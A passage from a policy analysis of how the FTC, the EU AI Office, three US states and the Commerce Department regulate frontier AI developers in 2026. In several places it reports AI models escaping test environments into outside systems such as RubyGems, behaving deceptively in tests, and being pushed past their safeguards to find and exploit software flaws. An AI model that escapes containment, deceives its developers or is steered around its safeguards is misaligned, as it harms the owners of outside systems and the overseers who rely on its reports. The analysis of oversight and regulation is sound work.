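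The FTC went further when it investigated AI safety. In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had been examining the two developers and METR, which evaluates advanced models. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, but also requested marketing materials and privacy policies.

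The request for marketing materials suggests how a consumer protection agency might build a legal case over AI safety. If a developer advertises its models as safe while its own records describe serious failures, the FTC can allege deception without deciding how much testing is enough. The developer could reduce that risk by testing more, but also by promising less, which would not improve safety. An unfairness case would avoid this problem, but the agency would have to show that incidents with unreleased models injured consumers or were likely to.

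On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) notes that Anthropic had warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny and possible changes to its models' design. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic has to answer the questions even though outsiders can't tell whether the agency singled it out because of its incidents, its poor relations with the administration, or neither.

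### An agency that answers to the president

For most of the FTC's history, a president couldn't dismiss commissioners for enforcement choices he disliked. The five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats, without alleging any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

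The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to remove the people who use that power on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners. The majority argued that removal at will keeps officials accountable to the president and the president accountable to voters. It added that agencies free of presidential control often become more subservient to Congress, so they are less independent than they seem.

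Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) calls the ruling a major expansion of presidential control, but for AI companies the ruling mostly confirmed how the FTC was already working. Six months before the Court ruled, the agency had withdrawn the Rytr order, citing a White House plan. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force while leading the agency's investigation of AI developers. Holding both roles may help the government coordinate its response to safety incidents, but it also makes it harder for a company to believe its case is separate from its other dealings with the White House.

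The ruling makes the FTC's informal precedents less dependable, though it does not change the tests for deception and unfairness, and a company can still ask a court to reject the agency's reading of them. A 20-year consent order lasts as long as five presidential terms, and a president who dislikes it can now replace the commissioners who want to keep it. A company deciding whether to copy Rite Aid's testing programme must consider what both the current FTC and the next one might want. It may reasonably choose the cheaper option if the programme would take years to build.

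The president can't dismiss state attorneys general, who enforce bans on unfair and deceptive practices similar to the FTC's. On the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A developer that adjusts its safeguards only to federal enforcement priorities could still lose in state court.

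## Who decides what the EU AI Act demands of the largest models?

The FTC applies a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices to AI, whereas the EU wrote the AI Act with large language models in mind. The Act's duties for their providers are more specific, but most still depend on a word such as "adequate" or "sufficiently". The European Commission interprets those words, investigates providers and fines them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. Providers won't get different answers from regulators in Dublin and Hamburg, but a mistake or change of mind at the Commission affects the whole EU market at once.

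The AI Office does most of the daily work, but it isn't independent in the way a data protection authority is. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, so politically appointed commissioners are responsible for what the Office does.

### The written duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, and providers of models with systemic risk also have those in Article 55. The table shows the wording in each duty that takes judgment to apply.

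| Duty | Wording that needs judgment | What an official has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities (53) | "up-to-date" | How soon a provider must record a change to the model |
| Inform companies that build on the model (53) | "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations | Which weaknesses the provider must disclose |
| Have a copyright policy (53) | "state-of-the-art technologies" | Which tools for detecting copyright opt-outs are good enough |
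| Publish a summary of the training content (53) | "sufficiently detailed" | Whether a vague entry in the summary will do |
| Evaluate the model (55) | "state of the art" | Which tests a provider can no longer leave out |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (55) | "possible" risks | Which risks are too remote to matter, and how much mitigation is enough |
| Report serious incidents (55) | "relevant information", "without undue delay" | What to report, and how quickly |
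| Protect the model and its infrastructure (55) | "adequate level" of cybersecurity | Which attackers, or which escapes, the provider must be able to stop |

The first four duties are more clearly defined. Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of both kinds of documentation, and the AI Office has issued a template for the training summary. Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. Article 55 contains no list of tests or security measures, so officials have the most discretion over the most capable models.

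The Act identifies most of the largest models by their training compute. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs). A developer can work this out before training starts, so the threshold is a rule. But the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model can also qualify if it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. A developer just below the threshold therefore can't be sure that Article 55 won't apply to it.

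### What a company gets for signing the Code

The Code of Practice turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all providers, and its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it.

Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, which sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that limit. Suppose one developer decides not to release any model that can break into an ordinary company's network without human help, while another draws the line at power grids. Both can follow the Code, but the first has set itself a much stricter duty. The AI Office can challenge a limit it thinks is too generous, but it then has to argue against a detailed document written by people who know the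 model far better than its staff do.

Regulators can still hold a signatory to the limits it set for itself. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by signing, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, among other things, to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies keep these promises. That would be easier than proving that security was not "adequate", since the company has already written down what it considers acceptable.

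Under Article 53, providers that sign the Code "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) gives them a legal presumption that they comply. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

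The practical advantage of signing is easier treatment. Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests for information and to answer in more detail. Meta, the most prominent developer that had not signed by May 2026, could therefore have the same safeguards as a signatory and spend more proving that it does. But this trust is a matter of policy, so officials can withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and are now the two companies closest to a formal case.

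### A law full of "may"

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had five main powers over these providers. Every one of them is optional.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | *May* demand documents and other information | The information must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | *May* test a model, appoint outside experts and demand access | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk |
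| Measures (Article 93) | *May* require a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Commitments (Article 93) | *May* make a provider's promises binding and end the matter | The provider must offer them during a dialogue about a systemic risk |
| Fines (Article 101) | *May* fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

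The Commission could leave all five powers unused without breaching any of these articles, but under Article 91, a provider that receives a request "shall supply" the information.

The AI Office can choose whether to hold a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access or measures. Article 92 requires it to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before testing a model. It can also act on an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

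Article 93 lets the Commission require "appropriate measures" to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which makes non-EU providers appoint a representative, but it doesn't mention Article 55. An official who thinks a frontier model's security is inadequate therefore can't use this power to order an improvement. She can first evaluate the model and, if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, require mitigation. She can also propose a fine or a market restriction. A negotiated promise is likely to be quicker than any of these, so the omission gives both sides a reason to settle. Christoph compares such commitments to those in EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

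Article 101 also sets a single maximum fine for all breaches, so a misleading answer to a request for information carries the same maximum as dangerously weak security. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 3 percent of turnover. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

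When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any promises the company made in the Code. The article doesn't specify whether those promises should raise or lower the fine, so an official could give a signatory credit for its effort or treat a broken promise as a sign of negligence. An appeal is also risky, because the Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as cancel or reduce it.

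### The procedure

The Commission filled in many of the details with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. It lets officials ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change its state while it is running. They aren't limited to what the provider's own employees can see. They may also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal how they are testing the model. This prevents the provider from preparing for the tests, but it also makes the results harder for the provider to dispute.

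All of this access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is also for the Commission to judge. Providers can object to an outside expert who isn't independent. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must look at the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check could rule out many of the people best qualified to test a frontier model, since developers are their main customers.

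The most powerful provision lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, even before it opens a case. It needs only a "prima facie" finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight. Italy's block on ChatGPT showed how quickly a company will negotiate once it loses a market, and an interim measure could cover the entire EU.

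In an ordinary case, the Commission "may initiate proceedings" that could lead to a fine. It then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the documents mentioned in the findings. If the Commission finds no grounds to act, it must close the case with a decision. It may later reopen the case if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments or the risks change significantly.

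The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer may have replaced its model several times before it ends.

### From dialogue to the first requests

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says the AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. It calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and plans to continue and perhaps intensify them. Officials may use their formal powers when the talks are "not sufficient". This approach also suits the AI Office because its staff is small.

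The first formal requests were the August letters to more than 30 providers, sent about three weeks after the powers took effect. According to Soares, the safety questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that hadn't published a summary of their training data. This requirement was an easy one to start with because officials can see whether a summary exists without testing anything.

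Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, told Soares that the AI Office already had the powers it needed but lacked the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had reached outside systems during testing were not formal proceedings, though Euronews called them an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work.

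On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes the report to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. They also said the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether any organisations based in the EU were affected.

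There is less evidence for this than the number of headlines suggests. The Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), for instance, credits Bloomberg in its headline, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. In the only official statement, which is more cautious, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had announced no formal case, found no breach and imposed no fine.

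According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's report concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had accessed three companies' systems during a test. The Commission may be treating Google differently because it disclosed its incident later or the incident was less serious, but outsiders can't tell.

If the cases open, they will probably take a while. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks those cases still made platforms take the law more seriously.

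### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Any case about the summer's incidents will have to address the Act's exemption for research. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, so on this view the duties can begin months before anyone outside the company uses the model.

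Besides Article 55's reference to risks from a model's "development", several parts of the Act support the Commission's view that it covers models before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, which would be strange if the Act did not apply to such models until release. According to Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by a model's development as well as by its use.

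The objection is that the AI Act is a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Article 1, in the copy on ETO AGORA, describes this part of the Act as rules for "the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites two provisions that support the objection more strongly. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes the research itself from the Act.

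Both sides can quote Recital 97. Under one sentence, the duties "should apply once" a provider places a model on the market, but under another a few lines later (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the exemptions are in the articles. The product-law reading therefore seems stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory. It is weaker for a model intended for customers, because Article 55 requires the provider to address risks from the model's development.

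| Situation | If the duties begin with training | If the duties begin at release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a large training run | It must assess the systemic risks and secure the model | It can choose its own precautions |
| It tests the model internally | It must contain the model adequately and be able to show how | It needs no containment under the Act, but should keep records for a later release |
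| The model reaches an outside system | It must report a serious incident | It owes no report under the Act, though other laws may apply |
| It abandons the model | It can still face a fine for earlier failures | The duties never applied |
| It releases the model in the EU | The duties continue | The duties begin, including for risks that stem from development |

An in-between case is a developer that uses an unreleased model to run part of a service it sells. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that writes code for a public chatbot might therefore count as on the market, depending on what "essential" means. The exemption also does not apply if the model being tested is already on sale, even if the test is confidential.

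Whether the exemption applies could also depend on a test's effects. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials think the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory. The article doesn't identify the officials, so this is weak evidence of the Commission's position. Article 2(8) gives the view some support because it doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase seems to describe a planned trial outside the laboratory, and a company whose model escaped by accident would object that it had planned to keep the model inside.

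Bloomberg's sources described a subtler argument, in which the breach would be a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the company should have foreseen the danger, rather than that the Act prohibits an escape. It would still have to overcome the exemption.

The dispute also affects what the Commission can do about an unreleased model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But if the product-law reading is right, a model still in research isn't a "general-purpose AI model", and Article 92 doesn't apply to it. Ordering a recall wouldn't help either, because nobody has bought the model yet. Pandit adds that a company can claim to have shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could require safeguards for the testing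 itself, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

A developer that already sells models in the EU will probably follow much of the Commission's reading even if it disagrees, because it needs to keep dealing with the AI Office and because sealing a test environment costs much less than losing a case with 3 percent of its turnover at stake. A laboratory with no European customers has far less reason to comply, even if its experiments are just as dangerous.

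### When does an escape become a serious incident?

In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Soares says that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident and that the Commission has admitted OpenAI didn't. Soares may be right that a report was required, but the Commission has not published a decision explaining why.

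Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their consequences. An incident counts if an AI system directly or indirectly caused a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not mention a model escaping from a test.

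On a narrow reading, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems incident only if it led to one of those harms. A developer would find out what its model had done, look for damage and stolen personal data, and record its conclusions. If it found nothing serious, it would not have to report the incident. The weakness of this approach is that the company judges how serious its own accident was, and may not know what happened on somebody else's servers.

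A broader reading would treat unauthorised access to an outside system as serious enough in itself, perhaps as harm to property. The developer would then have to tell the AI Office soon after discovering the escape, before it knew the full consequences, and explain how it planned to prevent another. This would give officials early warning of problems that other laboratories might share. But officials would also have to read reports of many incidents in which little happened, and the reading stretches a definition that requires harm to have occurred.

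For OpenAI, the Code may matter more than this definition. As a signatory, it has agreed to report cyber incidents, so it could owe a report even if nobody suffered serious harm. A company that hasn't signed could reasonably rely on the narrow reading. If the Act doesn't cover models in testing at all, neither company would have a statutory duty to report, although OpenAI would still have to account for its commitment under the Code.

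The date of the incident complicates any penalty. In May the duty to report applied, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that a failure to report continues until the company reports, so some of the breach took place after that date.

Developers also have to consider how regulators will respond to their reports. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests because their voluntary documents were insufficient, not to punish them for coming forward, but another company might still conclude that it is safer to say little. Officials could reduce that concern without changing the definition by treating prompt reports leniently when they decide whether to open a case or how much to fine.

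## How much is left to officials in American rules for frontier AI?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and each state's attorney general decides whether to sue those that don't. The federal government has no such statute. In June 2026 it instead issued an order under export controls, which usually keep sensitive technology away from hostile states, and Anthropic withdrew two models the day it received the order.

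### Three states with one template

Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which in Illinois is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Both thresholds are fixed rules, so an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition.

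The three laws differ most in how quickly a developer must report a "critical safety incident". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for California and New York.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
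| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can sue | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for filing a disclosure statement, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

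The vague terms are easiest to see in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which passed the first chamber. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps this definition. The numbers are precise, but someone must still decide how likely a disaster has to be to count as foreseeable, and how much help from the model counts as material. Developers must also update their frameworks "as appropriate". They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances".

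The penalties are small for large frontier developers. A first violation in Illinois can cost one at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. By comparison, a company with $10 billion in revenue would risk about $300 million under the AI Act. California lawmakers cut the proposed cap from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, according to a legislative bill analysis.

California's attorney general has some room to raise the total penalty. The cap applies to each violation, but the penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), contains no rule for counting violations. A developer that skips a promised test on three models may have committed one violation or three.

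SB 53 seems to have led to no public enforcement actions in its first eleven months, and the main duties in New York and Illinois haven't started. Nobody yet knows how an attorney general will read any of these terms. If an attorney general never acts, the people at risk can't sue under these laws instead.

### Why promising less can mean owing less

In California and Illinois, a developer can face a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company therefore writes much of its own standard, as does a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice.

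Suppose two developers each release a model after two weeks of testing by their own staff. The first had promised to give outside experts six weeks with every new model, while the second had promised to consult them "where useful". The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't.

The Illinois bill's minimum requirements for a developer's framework are mostly about which topics it covers. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, protection of unreleased model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. An attorney general could argue that a framework that omits one of them doesn't comply. But the bill sets no danger threshold, and it doesn't expressly let officials reject a company's threshold as too lenient. The EU's AI Office has a stronger position because it can measure a framework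 against the AI Act's separate duty to mitigate systemic risk.

A developer can also weaken an inconvenient promise in its framework. Illinois allows this but requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company relaxes its testing policy on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes its reasons three weeks later, officials would have to decide whether it followed its framework.

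The best argument for this design is that legislators didn't know which thresholds to set. Publication lets customers, journalists and rival laboratories compare promises, and a company that promises very little may look careless. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reports that the legislature wanted more transparency but recognised that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The law still puts the most careful companies at the greatest legal risk, because they have made more promises that they could break, and this gives their lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in those promises.

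Illinois adds an annual audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The audit should reveal when a company ignores its own promises, which an attorney general with no AI specialists could easily miss. However, it won't do much about a weak framework, since the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework, not whether it is demanding enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year still has some reason to interpret "substantially" generously.

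Officials may also hear about fewer incidents than the short deadlines suggest. Under the Illinois definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A model's escape from a test into another company's servers probably doesn't count either if nobody is hurt, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves a similar gap. The 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

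### The executive order and the export ban

Federal officials have acted much faster, with far less written down. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. Conner starts with an executive order that disclaims any such system.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to measure AI models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those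 partners. The order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and a later section leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, though a developer might have concluded from the disclaimer that it could release a model without permission. The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days later.

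On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, its newest public model, and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

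Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because in it Commerce privately informs a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Commerce had never used one this broadly.

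On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, among other conditions. The law firm Spencer Fane reports further commitments, including giving the government access to frontier models before release, sharing information about ways around their safeguards, and setting aside computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to require a licence again.

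### The government's reasons and the objections

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards and could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If that was right, there was a good case for acting at once and in private, because a public consultation takes months and publishing the evidence might have taught attackers the method. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but still thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

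Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that no developer could currently make a model impossible to trick. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, but outsiders can't check either side's account because the government hasn't published its evidence.

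The objection about notice is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models were. Commerce's export bureau had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website when Commerce treated remote access to Anthropic's models as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which the bureau would not need if it already had that power. On 11 June, a careful export lawyer at Anthropic could have read all the published guidance and advised that the company didn't need a licence.

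Secrecy made the decision harder to test. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied, whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the export statute, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

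An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks, which may leave the court with little to decide. As with the FTC's settlement with Rytr, officials could still rely on the legal theory even though no judge has approved it.

The doubts about consistency are harder to resolve. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labelled the company a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected officials were singling it out. The government may equally have had classified evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. If the government had published even a general standard, one of these explanations would have been more plausible.

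### Has voluntary access become licensing?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner's argument than the Anthropic ban. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

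OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls the limited release a short-term step and says this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. So officials helped decide who could use the model first and when everyone else got it, which is much of what a licensing authority does.

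Conner sets out the full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the Anthropic ban showed other developers what might happen if they declined a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar argument in June, so the view isn't confined to the president's usual opponents.

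The White House rejects Conner's account, and an official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Conner also writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused one before 12 June. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, and Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch. The ban may have been a hurried response to a security warning rather than a penalty for staying outside the system.

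Other developers can still feel threatened by it, whatever Lutnick intended. Industry executives told Ramkumar (2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*) that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. For the few companies with the strongest closed models, early access is therefore close to mandatory in practice, although no written rule requires it. Calling this "licensing" may overstate the protections companies have. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal, whereas OpenAI had received only a request, with no formal decision to appeal.

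Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent process set by statute. Both disagree with the administration mainly about who should write the criteria and whether developers should be able to read them.

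### What another developer could learn

The administration finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Another developer about to release a closed model that finds software flaws about as well as Fable 5 would be unable to tell from public documents whether the model is covered, because the NSA's threshold is classified. Ramkumar's sources say the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, and that companies and the White House could interpret this differently. The developer can ask the government, as the executive order allows, but asking already involves officials in the release.

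A company also cannot tell which safeguards would be enough. Fable 5 had undergone thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, and still lost its market overnight. Anthropic's later commitments are the nearest thing to a checklist, but when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred only to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another company could copy every commitment without knowing which ones had mattered, or whether the evaluation had changed for some other reason.

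The developer could avoid the review by releasing the model's weights, since the framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. That may protect a part of the industry the administration wants to encourage. But it is an odd exemption for a safety review, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

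A developer's safest course is probably to show officials every powerful closed model early, accept a limited launch if they ask for one, and leave a few weeks in the schedule for it. This is easier for companies that already talk to the White House. Officials explained the finished framework to executives from leading AI companies on 4 August, while a smaller developer had to rely on press reports about it. Some in the industry had already begun to miss the Biden administration's approach to regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

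## When does guidance from sector regulators become an obligation?

Frontier developers in the United States have to guess at criteria that the government keeps secret. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and employers usually know more about what is expected of them, because their regulators publish guidance explaining how they interpret the law or plan to enforce it. Guidance doesn't bind companies as a statute does, but a company that ignores it can face much the same consequences as if it did.

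### How advice gains force

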